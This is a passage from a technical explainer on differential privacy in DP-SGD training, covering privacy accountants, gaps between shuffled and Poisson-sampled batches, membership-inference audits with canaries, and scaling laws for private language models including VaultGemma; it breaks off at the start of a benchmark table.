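the logarithm of its moment generating function, for a range of positive values of λ. A large λ gives more weight to rare, large losses. For independent losses these functions add, so T steps have T·K(λ). Markov's inequality, applied to e^(λL), then limits the probability that the total loss exceeds ε to at most e^(T·K(λ) − λε). Setting this equal to δ gives

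ε = (T·K(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The result is valid for every λ, so the accountant tries many and keeps the smallest ε.

For small q, Abadi and colleagues also proved that K(λ) is at most about q²λ(λ + 1)/((1 − q)σ²), provided that σ ≥ 1, q < 1/(16σ) and λ ≤ σ² ln(1/(qσ)). In the MNIST run, the last condition limits λ to 8.8, which is below the value that gives the smallest ε, so computing K(λ) numerically is better.

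Mironov turned this bookkeeping into a definition of privacy. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where the average is over outcomes drawn from Q. A mechanism satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy if the divergence between its outputs on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ρ. With λ = α − 1, the divergence is K(λ)/λ, so the two methods record the same information. As α approaches 1 the divergence becomes the average privacy loss, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the largest possible loss, which is the ε of differential privacy with δ = 0.

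Two properties make the definition convenient. At any fixed order the values of ρ add over steps, even when the steps differ or each depends on the last. And ρ converts to an ordinary guarantee by

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Concentrated differential privacy, a related definition, requires a single linear bound on the moments to hold at every order. Mironov's definition applies to one order at a time, which suits sampled steps because their moments stay small at low orders and grow very rapidly at high ones.

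For a whole-number order, expanding the power of the mixture gives an exact formula for one sampled step:

e^((α−1)ρ) = Σ binom(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), summed over k from 0 to α.

In the MNIST run, the best whole-number order is 17. At that order, one step has ρ ≈ 0.000134, and 3,516 steps add up to 0.47. The conversion adds ln(10⁵)/16 = 0.72, for a total of ε = 1.19, the value that Bu and colleagues also report from the moments accountant. At order 10, the steps add up to only 0.27, but the conversion adds 1.28, so ε is 1.55. At order 18, the conversion adds less than at order 17, but the last term of the sum, q^α·e^(α(α−1)/(2σ²)), has begun to dominate, and ε rises to 1.29.

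Mironov and colleagues also proved that the divergence with z* present in the first distribution is at least as large as the divergence with the two distributions exchanged, so an accountant only has to compute the first. They derived a per-step bound, ρ ≤ 2αq²/σ², which is within a small constant factor of the exact value. But the bound requires σ ≥ 4, q < 1/5 and limits on α, and many training runs, including this one, use less noise. Their numerical procedure works for any order α.

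Most of the excess in the figure of 1.19 comes from the conversion. Markov's inequality counts an outcome in full as soon as its loss passes ε, whereas the exact expression for δ gives it a weight of 1 − e^(ε−L). Working from that expression gives a tighter conversion:

ε = ρ + ln(1 − 1/α) + (ln(1/δ) − ln α)/(α − 1).

At order 17, the newer conversion reduces ε from 1.19 to 0.95 without changing the training run or the moments. Two programs can both use Rényi accounting and still give values of ε that differ by a quarter because one uses the older conversion.

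### The central-limit approximation

A sum of many small random losses should be close to normally distributed. Dong and colleagues prove a corresponding central limit theorem, that the combination of many very private steps approaches μ-Gaussian differential privacy for some μ. If the steps are exactly Gaussian, with parameters μ₁, …, μ_T, then the combination is too, with μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²).

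Bu and colleagues worked out the limit for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling:

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The formula follows from the average and variance of the sampled privacy loss. Over T steps, these are μ²/2 and μ², the same as for the privacy loss in distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1).

For the MNIST run, 1/σ² is 0.592 and e^0.592 − 1 is 0.807. Multiplying 0.807 by T gives 2,837. The square root of that is 53.3, and multiplying the root by q gives μ = 0.227. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact conversion used for a single release gives ε ≈ 0.83, which again matches the published value.

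The parameter μ is easier to interpret than a single (ε, δ) pair. With μ = 0.227, an observer who starts at even odds and guesses whether z* was in the data will be right at most 54.5% of the time. A single pair can make the mechanism look much less private than it is. For another of their runs, with σ = 1.1 and 60 passes, Bu and colleagues compare the smallest possible sum of the observer's false-alarm and miss rates, where 100% means that the observer learns nothing. The central-limit value is 77.6%, but the pair from the moments accountant, ε = 3.01 with δ = 10⁻⁵, guarantees only that the sum is at least 9.4%.

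But the central-limit value is an approximation, not an upper bound, and it can be too small. Bu and colleagues prove that it becomes exact as T grows with q√T held constant, and they report good accuracy in the settings they tried. Gopi and colleagues tested a run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷ and found that the central-limit value significantly understated ε, while a Rényi accountant significantly overstated it. These findings are consistent because a central limit theorem is most accurate in the middle of a distribution and least accurate in the tail, and a δ of 10⁻⁷ depends entirely on the tail. The sampled loss also has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and less noise makes it longer.

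The formula fails at very low noise. With σ = 0.1, the term e^(1/σ²) is 2.7 × 10⁴³, and no realistic number of steps would make the sum of losses approximately normal.

### Computing the whole distribution of the loss

The remaining approach is to compute the distribution of the total loss directly. The distribution of a sum of independent variables is the convolution of their distributions. If ω is the density of the loss in one step, Koskela and colleagues give the exact slack as

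δ(ε) = ∫ (1 − e^(ε−s)) · ω_T(s) ds, integrated over s from ε to infinity,

where ω_T is the convolution of T copies of ω. Their program cuts ω off at a large value in each direction and records it on an evenly spaced grid. It applies the fast Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication, raises each value to the power T, and transforms back. It then adds up the part of the result above ε. To find ε for a chosen δ, the program repeats the last step with Newton's method.

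In one of their tests, with q = 0.01, σ = 1.5, 10,000 steps and ε = 1, the computed δ was 0.0491 on a grid of 50,000 points and 0.0496 on grids of 100,000 or more. The central-limit formula gives 0.0494 for the same run, so it is accurate when δ is this large. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extended the error analysis to runs whose steps differ, for example because σ changes during training.

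The grid introduces a small rounding error at each step, and these errors can build up over a long run. Gopi and colleagues shift the recorded distribution so that its average matches the true one. The rounding errors then average to zero and mostly cancel, so the grid spacing needs to shrink only as 1/√T, instead of 1/T, as the number of steps T grows. For identical steps, computing time grows roughly as √T, compared with T^1.5 for the earlier method. The earlier method's published program also became unstable beyond 2,000 steps in tests by Gopi and colleagues. Their own method returns upper and lower limits on the true ε. Its main practical restriction is that the program accepts only values of δ above 10⁻¹⁰ because of the limits of computer arithmetic.

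For the MNIST run, a saddle-point approximation to the exact integral puts ε at about 0.86. The central-limit value of 0.83 is therefore slightly too small, while the 1.19 from the moments accountant is nearly 40% too large. Bu and colleagues published both of those values for six runs with the same q and δ:

| σ | Passes | μ | ε, central limit | ε, moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
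| 1.1 | 60 | 0.57 | 2.32 | 3.01 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 1.13 | 5.07 | 7.10 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 2.00 | 9.98 | 13.27 |
| 0.55 | 68 | 2.76 | 14.98 | 18.72 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.78 | 31.12 | 32.40 |

In every row, the true ε is at most the value in the last column, but it may be above the central-limit value. The difference matters when engineers use an accountant to choose how much noise to add. Bu and colleagues suggest using the smaller central-limit values to train with less noise. For 20 passes at ε = 1.34, the moments accountant requires σ = 1.3, while the central-limit formula allows σ = 1.06. But the formula doesn't give an upper bound on ε, so a program that relies on it may exceed its stated ε. A numerical accountant allows less noise without that risk.

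Gopi and colleagues note that lowering a run's ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many passes over the data within the original budget, because at moderate ε the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

### Accountants in current use

*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) reports that Rényi and numerical accountants are both widely used, and that the libraries Opacus and JAX-Privacy include both kinds. TensorFlow Privacy, an older Google library, contains Rényi code by Mironov and colleagues and central-limit code by Bu and colleagues. The ε values in two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state the accountant, the sampling method and the definition of neighbouring datasets.

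Researchers call the numerical accountants lossless because they convert to (ε, δ) without slack, and usually expect them to give the smallest valid ε. They do so when both kinds of accountant start from the same worst-case pair of distributions, as with Poisson sampling and add-or-remove neighbours. Bok found an exception for fixed-size batches with replace-one neighbours. There, a lossless accountant needs a pair that is at least as easy to tell apart as the real outputs at every ε. No single pair of Gaussian mixtures meets this requirement, so the accountant has to combine two pairs into an artificial one that is worse than anything DP-SGD can produce.

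A Rényi accountant only needs a pair that is worst at a single order α, and a real pair of mixtures is enough. Bok shows that in the worst case the old gradient, its replacement and the origin form an isosceles triangle in two dimensions, rather than lying along one line. With the resulting formula, the Rényi accountant gave a smaller ε than the lossless one for a range of settings, though not all.

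### When the observer knows the batches

All of these values assume that the observer does not know which batches contained the example. Bu and colleagues specify that the program must never release the batch it has drawn. If an observer learns that z* was in a particular batch, or would have been had it been in the dataset, the unshifted part of the mixture disappears and that step must be analyzed with q = 1. The step then contributes μ = 1/σ, and k such steps together give √k/σ.

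An example in the MNIST run appears in 15 batches on average. For an observer who knows which 15, μ is √15/1.3 = 2.98, which gives ε ≈ 16.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.86. Even one known batch gives ε ≈ 3.2, which is higher than the ε of the whole run for an observer who does not know the batches. A fixed or predictable batch order removes the protection, as a leaked log would. Even if the order is secret and random, these values do not apply to a program that shuffles the data instead of drawing Poisson samples.

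In federated learning, the server usually chooses which clients take part in each round, so sampling clients does not protect them against the server. Someone who intercepts a client's message also knows whose text produced it. If the client adds noise before sending its gradient, the relevant figure for the text behind that message is μ = 1/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier of that single message, however small the ε that the accountant reports for the training run. The mathematical limits on reconstruction are derived from the same pairs of distributions, sampled or unsampled, so an attack experiment has to be matched to the right pair before its result can be compared with a reported ε.

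## Where the reported guarantee and the actual training differ

The ε from a privacy accountant is usually proved for training that uses Poisson sampling and an observer who sees every noisy step. Most training code shuffles the data instead, which can make the real ε much larger than the reported one. However, leakage is probably smaller in practice because most attackers see only the finished model. Researchers measure both effects with audits, which attack the training program and use the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on ε.

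### Shuffled batches reported as Poisson samples

A program that shuffles puts the examples in random order, cuts the list into batches of equal size b, and uses every example exactly once per pass, which suits storage that reads data in sequence. Abadi and colleagues built their batches this way in 2016 but analysed them as independent samples, and most later work did the same. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed with a simple construction that the difference in privacy between the two can be large.

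Suppose every record is a number between −1 and 1, and its gradient is the number itself. All the records are −1 except one, which is +1 in the first dataset and blank in the second, where it contributes 0. With batches of three, an ordinary batch adds up to −3. The batch with the special record adds up to −1 if the record is +1 and −2 if it is blank. It stands out either way because it contains only two −1s. An observer who finds it only has to tell −1 from −2, which is as easy as if there had been no sampling. Under Poisson sampling, the program draws each record independently, so the other records reveal nothing about which batches include the special one.

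One numerical example is a single pass of 10,000 batches with σ = 0.4. Adding b to every sum centres ordinary batches on 0 and the special batch on 2 with the record or 1 without it. An observer who announces that the record is present if any noisy sum exceeds 2.18 will do so in 33% of runs with the record and 0.18% of runs without it. With Poisson sampling, the run satisfies ε = 4 with δ = 1.18 × 10⁻⁵, a guarantee that would limit the 33% to about 10%. With shuffling, Chua and colleagues show that ε = 4 requires a δ of at least 0.226, nearly as high as the 0.244 for batches in a fixed, known order.

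With the same number of batches and δ = 10⁻⁶, they found:

| σ | ε, Poisson sampling | ε, shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

The values for shuffling are lower bounds, and nobody has a tight upper bound. But shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, so the ε for an observer who knows the batches (about 16.5 in the MNIST run) is a valid but pessimistic guarantee for a shuffled run. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar proved upper bounds specifically for shuffling, but in many settings these are no better than the fixed-order bound.

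At very large ε, the comparison reverses because Poisson sampling can put the same record into several batches in one pass. Its rarest outcomes therefore reveal more than a single use of the record can.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues extended the lower bounds to several passes. If the program shuffles once and keeps the order, E passes are equivalent to a single pass with noise σ/√E. If it reshuffles before every pass, they sort the possible outcomes of a pass into bins by the largest noisy sum, compute each bin's probability with and without the record, and combine the passes with a numerical accountant. Binning discards information, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

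Models trained to predict clicks on 46 million online advertisements were similar with shuffled and Poisson-sampled batches at the same σ. At the same small ε, shuffling produced worse models because it needed more noise, even under lower bounds that favour it.

Their truncated Poisson sampler, which caps the batch size, makes the standard analysis usable on large datasets. If Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds the cap, truncation adds at most T(1 + e^ε)Ψ to δ. They suggest a cap high enough to keep this increase below a hundred-thousandth of δ. For data that do not fit in memory, they first sample the list of batches each example will join, then use a distributed system to group the examples by batch.

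Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues showed in 2024 that drawing a new batch of fixed size at each step gives a weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling. In balls-and-bins sampling, which Chua and others proposed in 2025, each example joins one random batch per pass, as in shuffling, but independently of the other examples. Batch sizes therefore vary, so the placement of the other records does not reveal which batch holds the special one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that both Rényi and numerical accounting now cover this scheme.

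### How an audit works

An attacker who can tell whether a record was in the data more reliably than a claimed ε allows disproves the claim. A standard audit runs as follows:

1. Choose a record to plant, called a canary, such as an image with a wrong label.
2. Train many models, half of them with the canary and half without.
3. Give each run a score that should be higher when the canary is present. If only the final model is available, this can be how well the model fits the canary. If every step is available, it can combine the dot products of the noisy gradients with the canary's gradient.
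4. Guess "present" whenever the score exceeds a threshold, and count the false alarms and the misses.
5. Replace the two observed error rates with upper confidence limits, α for false alarms and β for misses.
6. Report ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α), or the same formula with α and β exchanged if that is larger.

Suppose the attacker guesses "present" in 300 of 1,000 runs with the canary and in 5 of 1,000 runs without it. The raw rates give ln(0.3/0.005) = 4.1. The 95% confidence limits are α = 0.0116 and β = 0.728, so the audit certifies only ε ≥ 3.15.

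The number of runs also limits the ε that an audit can certify. With 200 runs on each side, even a perfect attacker cannot prove an ε much above 4, because zero false alarms in 200 runs are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 2%. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs, and each run requires training a whole model.

Many researchers therefore assume that the attacker's possible error rates follow the curve for μ-Gaussian privacy. Under this assumption, a single pair of rates determines μ, and μ determines ε at any δ. In the example above, μ would be at least 1.66, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to ε ≈ 8 instead of 3.15. But Modi and colleagues prove that neither Poisson sampling nor hiding the intermediate steps preserves the Gaussian curve in general, so the estimate of 8 may be wrong.

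Researchers also often choose the best threshold on the same models they use to measure the error rates, which favours thresholds that do well by chance. The two shortcuts can have a large effect. Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST with a proven ε of 10 and a blank image as the canary. With both shortcuts, the audit gave an ε of 4.01. Without the Gaussian assumption it gave 1.44, and when they also chose the threshold on separate models it gave 0.89.

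### Audits of shuffled training

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested whether shuffling breaks published guarantees. Their attacker does not know which batch contains the canary, so it adds up the likelihood of the observed outputs over every batch that could contain it. It does this with and without the canary and uses the ratio of the two sums as its score, which separates the two cases at least as well as any other score.

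The audit covered 101 combinations of noise, batch count and passes over the data, taken from De and colleagues' experiments on images and Li and colleagues' experiments on language models. De and colleagues stated that they shuffled the data but reported ε for Poisson sampling. Li and colleagues did not mention shuffling, but their code used a standard data loader that shuffles. In about two thirds of the settings, the audit found an ε well above the claimed one. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

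| Dataset | σ | Passes | ε claimed | ε found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

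The gaps are widest for the text datasets, where σ is smallest. These audits ran a simplified mechanism with the same settings, in which the attacker chooses every gradient, as in the construction with −1s; they did not attack the trained models. The true ε of the shuffled algorithm could be higher than the audit shows, since ten million observations are too few to certify an ε much above 14 or 15. For the MNLI settings, the bound for a fixed order is ε ≈ 87 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so the true value is between 12.7 and 87.

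Annamalai and colleagues also tested less powerful attackers on real networks they trained. One attacker inserts the canary's gradient and a gradient in the opposite direction into every batch that does not contain the canary or its blank replacement. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with batches of 100 and a claimed ε of 1, this attack showed that the actual ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, it showed only that ε was at least 0.96, which does not contradict the claim.

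When the attacker inserted only the canary's own gradient, the leakage never exceeded the claimed ε, because the attacker could not use the other batches to tell which one contained the canary. The extra leakage from shuffling may therefore be small when the rest of the data are ordinary. But a differential privacy guarantee must hold whatever the other records are, and the reported ε does not.

### Observers who see only the final model

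Theorists have tried to prove a smaller ε for someone who sees only the finished model. Feldman, Mironov, Talwar and Thakurta showed in 2018 how to do this for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. If the loss is also smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step never moves two parameter vectors further apart, so the noise in later steps gradually masks the difference that one record made earlier. Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that the privacy loss stops growing after a certain number of steps if the parameters are also restricted to a bounded set.

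Neural networks have non-convex losses. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Annamalai showing that, for some non-convex losses, the final parameters from DP-SGD with Poisson sampling leak as much as the whole series of steps. Any better guarantee for the final model therefore needs some assumption about the loss.

*The Last Iterate Advantage*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, offers an estimate rather than a guarantee. It assumes that the loss is linear, so that each example's gradient stays the same throughout training. The final parameters then depend only on the sum of all the noisy gradients. Measured in units of C along the canary's gradient, the observer has to distinguish

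without the canary: N(0, Tσ²)

with the canary: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, Tσ²),

where the binomial term counts how often the program drew the canary. The observer can no longer look for individual steps in which the canary left a clear trace.

In the MNIST run with σ = 1.3 and 15 passes, the canary contributes about 15 to a sum whose noise has a standard deviation of 77. This gives μ ≈ 0.195 for an observer who sees only the sum, slightly below the 0.227 for one who sees every step. Hiding the individual steps reduces leakage much more when there is little noise. In the run with σ = 0.5 and 100 passes, the canary contributes about 100 against noise with the same standard deviation, which gives ε ≈ 6, compared with more than 30 from the accountants. If every step uses all the data, hiding the steps does not reduce leakage, because the sum provides as much evidence as the separate steps.

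In experiments, the heuristic predicted audit results fairly well, but the paper constructs artificial losses for which the heuristic underestimates the leakage. An engineer can therefore use it to plan a training run but not to guarantee a level of privacy.

Audit results depend heavily on the attacker's access. In 2021 and 2023, Nasr and others obtained lower bounds close to the proven ε with an attacker who inserts a chosen gradient and watches every step, so an accountant could not correctly report a much smaller ε for that attacker. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot later came close to the proven ε with an attacker who inserts gradients but sees only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro did so with an attacker who can only plant an image and examine the final model, although they helped the attacker by choosing worst-case starting parameters. Modi and colleagues call results within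 about 30% of the proven ε "nearly tight", and they note that the papers reporting such results used the statistical shortcuts described above.

With ordinary starting parameters, Modi and colleagues found much less leakage from planted images, or canaries. They audited models with a proven ε of 10, with both shortcuts in the attacker's favour. On MNIST, the audited ε ranged from 2.45 for a mislabelled digit to 3.71 for a blank image. On CIFAR-10, it was only 0.47 for a mislabelled image but 2.93 for the strongest canary, which points in the direction along which the training images vary least. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap to 10 reflects real protection and how much reflects weak attacks.

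### Audits from a single training run

Training hundreds of large networks takes too much compute. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) instead plant many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each of m canaries to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and ranks the canaries by score. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

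If training satisfies ε with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Guesses from a single run are not independent, but Steinke and colleagues prove that the chance of getting at least any given number right is no higher than if they were independent and each had that maximum success rate. A positive δ raises this bound by at most 2mδ. For example, if 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.25.

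An audit of a CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 4 certified an ε of at least 1.8 for an attacker who sees every training step. The canaries used in the audit lowered the model's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

More canaries or better attacks may not close this gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that even the best possible one-run audit can fall short of the true ε, for three reasons, each of which they illustrate with an algorithm that has no privacy at all:

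- An algorithm may publish one randomly chosen record. This exposes one person completely, but the auditor has to make guesses about many records and is right about only half of the others.
- An algorithm may publish the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publish nothing. A single run will usually miss the failure.
- An algorithm may publish only whether the number of 1s in the data is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other records can work out the last one, but the auditor chose all the records by coin flips and can learn nothing about any of them.

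The third problem, interference, matters most for DP-SGD because each step releases a sum over many gradients. Keinan and colleagues propose ways to reduce it, including an audit that adapts its guesses. They also show that for a one-run audit to reach the true ε, the algorithm's worst privacy loss must occur often enough, and in a way that the auditor can separate for each record. Steinke and colleagues had already proved that a one-run audit can reach the true ε for randomized response, which perturbs each person's answer separately.

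Xiang and colleagues studied the same problem in 2025 by treating an audit as the transmission of bits through a noisy channel. They also identified interference, but their tighter audit extracts more from the evidence a run provides by using the whole curve of error rates instead of a single ε. Keinan and colleagues, by contrast, described what no one-run audit can detect.

For now, one-run audits can give values of ε far below the proven bound. Modi and colleagues ran one with 500 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10 and got an ε of 0.20, where the proven value was 10. Annamalai and colleagues chose not to use one-run methods to test shuffling because the methods were not tight enough, even with powerful attackers.

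### Designing training to pass audits

Modi and colleagues propose treating the audited ε as a second target, alongside the proven one. Their method removes unusual examples during training. After every pass, it ranks the examples in each class by a score, such as the largest entry of the example's gradient, and permanently drops the few with the highest scores. Dropping five images per class after each pass removes about 8% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10 over 100 passes.

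Choosing which examples to drop based on the data could itself leak information, but this has been proved to leave the ε of DP-SGD unchanged if each score depends only on the example itself and on the model, which is already private. For example, if two neighbouring datasets have the scores {9, 5, 3} and {5, 3}, removing the highest from each leaves {5, 3} and {3}, which still differ in one record. The datasets therefore remain neighbours throughout training, and the usual accounting applies. The argument fails if a score uses an average over the whole dataset.

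In the MNIST audit with a blank image, filtering reduced the audited ε from 3.71 to 0, while test accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.9%. For the strongest canary on CIFAR-10, the audited ε fell from 2.93 to 0. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, accuracy at ε = 10 dropped from 87.7% to 83.1%. In a few settings the audited ε rose slightly, possibly by chance. A canary optimized to escape the filter lasted somewhat longer in training, but the program still removed it.

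These results are better evidence about known canaries than about ordinary records. A canary is an outlier by design, so a filter for outliers will usually catch it. Many of the improvements also disappear under strict statistics. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network at ε = 10, an audit that chose its threshold on separate models gave 0 both with and without the filter.

Attackers who control gradients can also exploit the filter. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled. The filter removed the larger gradients, which left nothing to cancel the smaller ones, and the audited ε for the whole group rose from 4.43 to 27.26.

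The filter also removes minority examples more often than others. In a test with coloured digits, where 95% of each class had the majority colour, it dropped between 21% and 28% of the minority examples and less than 1% of the rest. When the majority share was 99.5%, it dropped every minority example.

### Programming errors

If an audit certifies an ε above the proven value, either the proof or the program is wrong. In 2022, Tramèr and others audited an open-source implementation of a private training method and found, with more than 99.99% confidence, that it did not satisfy its claimed guarantee.

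Annamalai and colleagues looked for errors in how programs shuffle. Some programs shuffle only within a buffer because the dataset is too large to shuffle whole, so a record near the start of the file always ends up in one of the first few batches. With 10,000 records, a buffer of 1,000 and a claimed ε of 0.2, their audit found an ε of at least 1.12, compared with 0.31 for a full shuffle. The attacker did not need to know the buffer size and tried several values instead.

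Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order. Neighbouring records in the file then stay together, so a distinctive group can reveal which batch contains the canary. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code on GitHub, most of it for training without privacy, and found about 290 files with this order of operations and 10,800 with the correct one. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the mistake raised the audited ε from 0.09 to 1.00. Only the strongest of the three attackers, who controlled the gradients of all the records, could detect it. The other two had to leave most gradients unchanged.

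## What the noise costs in accuracy and computing power

Private training reduces accuracy because it adds noise with standard deviation σC/L to each coordinate of the average gradient, where L is the expected batch size. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call σ/L the noise-batch ratio and find it a better guide than σ to how well a model learns. Ordinary training also has random error because each batch is only a sample of the data, but in most practical settings the added noise is larger.

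### Larger batches and their limit

Suppose engineers train on a million texts for 10,000 steps and want ε = 2.25 with δ = 10⁻⁶. With batches of 1,000, they need σ ≈ 0.73, as calculated with a Rényi accountant, which puts noise of 0.00073C on each coordinate of the average. With batches of 10,000, the program draws each text ten times as often, so σ has to rise to about 2.3, but the noise on the average still falls to 0.00023C, less than a third as much. The larger batches require ten times as much computation, since the run makes 100 passes over the data instead of 10.

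A further tenfold increase, to batches of 100,000, achieves almost nothing. It requires σ ≈ 21, and the noise on the average only falls to 0.00021C. The central-limit formula for μ explains why. When σ is well above 1, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so μ ≈ q√T/σ. Substituting q = L/N gives

σ/L ≈ √T/(Nμ),

which does not depend on the batch size. From this point on, only more data, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee can reduce the noise. McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern with a numerical accountant: increasing the batch size, the dataset or ε alone brings diminishing returns, while increasing them together keeps reducing the noise.

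### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. For ordinary language models, Hoffmann and others found in 2022 that a fixed amount of computation gives the lowest loss with about 20 training tokens per parameter. In private training, the best use of computation also depends on ε and the number of records.

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words in a corpus of 3.3 billion words, cut into sequences of 512 tokens. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios (σ/L) from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶, as well as no noise, and recorded the loss over runs of up to 128,000 steps. Every run in the main experiment used batches of 1,024. To predict the loss for another batch size, they calculated the ratio it would need for a given ε and used the loss measured at that ratio.

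Their main results interpolate between these measurements, but they also fitted a formula. For a model with M parameters trained on n examples, it is

loss = E + A/M^0.47 + B/n^0.12 + K · s^0.95 · M^0.07,

where E, A, B and K are constants and

s = 1/(1 + e^(−(ln(σ/L) + 8)/1.6)).

The first three terms have the same form as in ordinary scaling laws, and the last is the penalty for noise. As the noise grows, s rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, passing ½ at σ/L ≈ 0.00034. In the example with a million texts, going from batches of 1,000 to 10,000 lowers s from 0.62 to 0.44. The factor M^0.07 makes the penalty about 17% larger for a model ten times the size. McKenna and colleagues chose the S-curve because a simple power of σ/L fitted badly at high noise, and they concede the choice is not very principled.

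For each ε and number of records, computation beyond a certain amount brings little or no improvement. The table gives the best settings at that amount for some cases, with δ = 10⁻⁸.

| Records | ε | Loss | Parameters | Batch size | Steps | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 4,100 |
| 1 million | 64 | 2.82 | 49 million | 190,000 | 12,000 | 22,000 |
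| 10 million | 4 | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| 10 million | 64 | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |

Using ten times as many records improved the model about as much as raising ε sixteenfold. An organization with a large dataset can therefore offer a much stronger privacy guarantee for similar model quality.

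The best private models are small for the amount of computation used to train them. Training the model in the last row takes 4.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Under the 20-token rule, the same computation would train an ordinary model of about 19 billion parameters. Private training does better with a smaller model because it needs the computation for large batches. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary training.

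Choosing model and batch sizes by the ordinary rule wastes computation in private training. With 10 million records and 10¹⁹ operations, McKenna and colleagues compared a model of 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, close to what that rule suggests, with smaller models and larger batches. The large model performed very badly at most values of ε. Well-chosen settings matched the best of the fixed configurations they tried with a fifth of the computation.

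These predictions assume that the loss depends on the batch size only through σ/L. When McKenna and colleagues tested this with real batches of 128 to 8,192, it held at low noise. At higher noise, smaller batches gave a lower loss at the same σ/L. The researchers ruled out the learning rate as the cause and found the same effect in separate training code, but could not explain it. The predictions may therefore be somewhat inaccurate for the very large batches that the researchers recommend. Batch size can also affect privacy when ε and δ are fixed. Among runs with ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁸ and nearly the same loss, a membership attack could do substantially better at some batch sizes than at others, because a single (ε, δ) pair is only one point on the privacy curve.

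### VaultGemma

Google used a revised version of these laws to plan the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma. It trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy. The final settings were a noise multiplier of σ = 0.614, an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and 100,000 training steps. According to *VaultGemma*, the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

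VaultGemma's training data contains about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, and its privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2.0, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to each sequence. This δ is close to 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, although the usual advice is to set it far below 1/n. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that it could use the saved computation for larger batches. Training ran on 2,048 TPU chips with room for 524,288 sequences per update. This limit was nearly nine standard deviations above the expected batch size, so the program almost never had to drop a sequence.

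At this batch size, the noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶C, so the whole noise vector is about 0.04C long. In the earlier example of GPT-2 with batches of 1,024, it was 10.9C long. VaultGemma was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, in roughly four passes over the data. Under the 20-token rule, the same amount of computation would have trained an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters.

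Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The benchmark names missing from the paper's table are in Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
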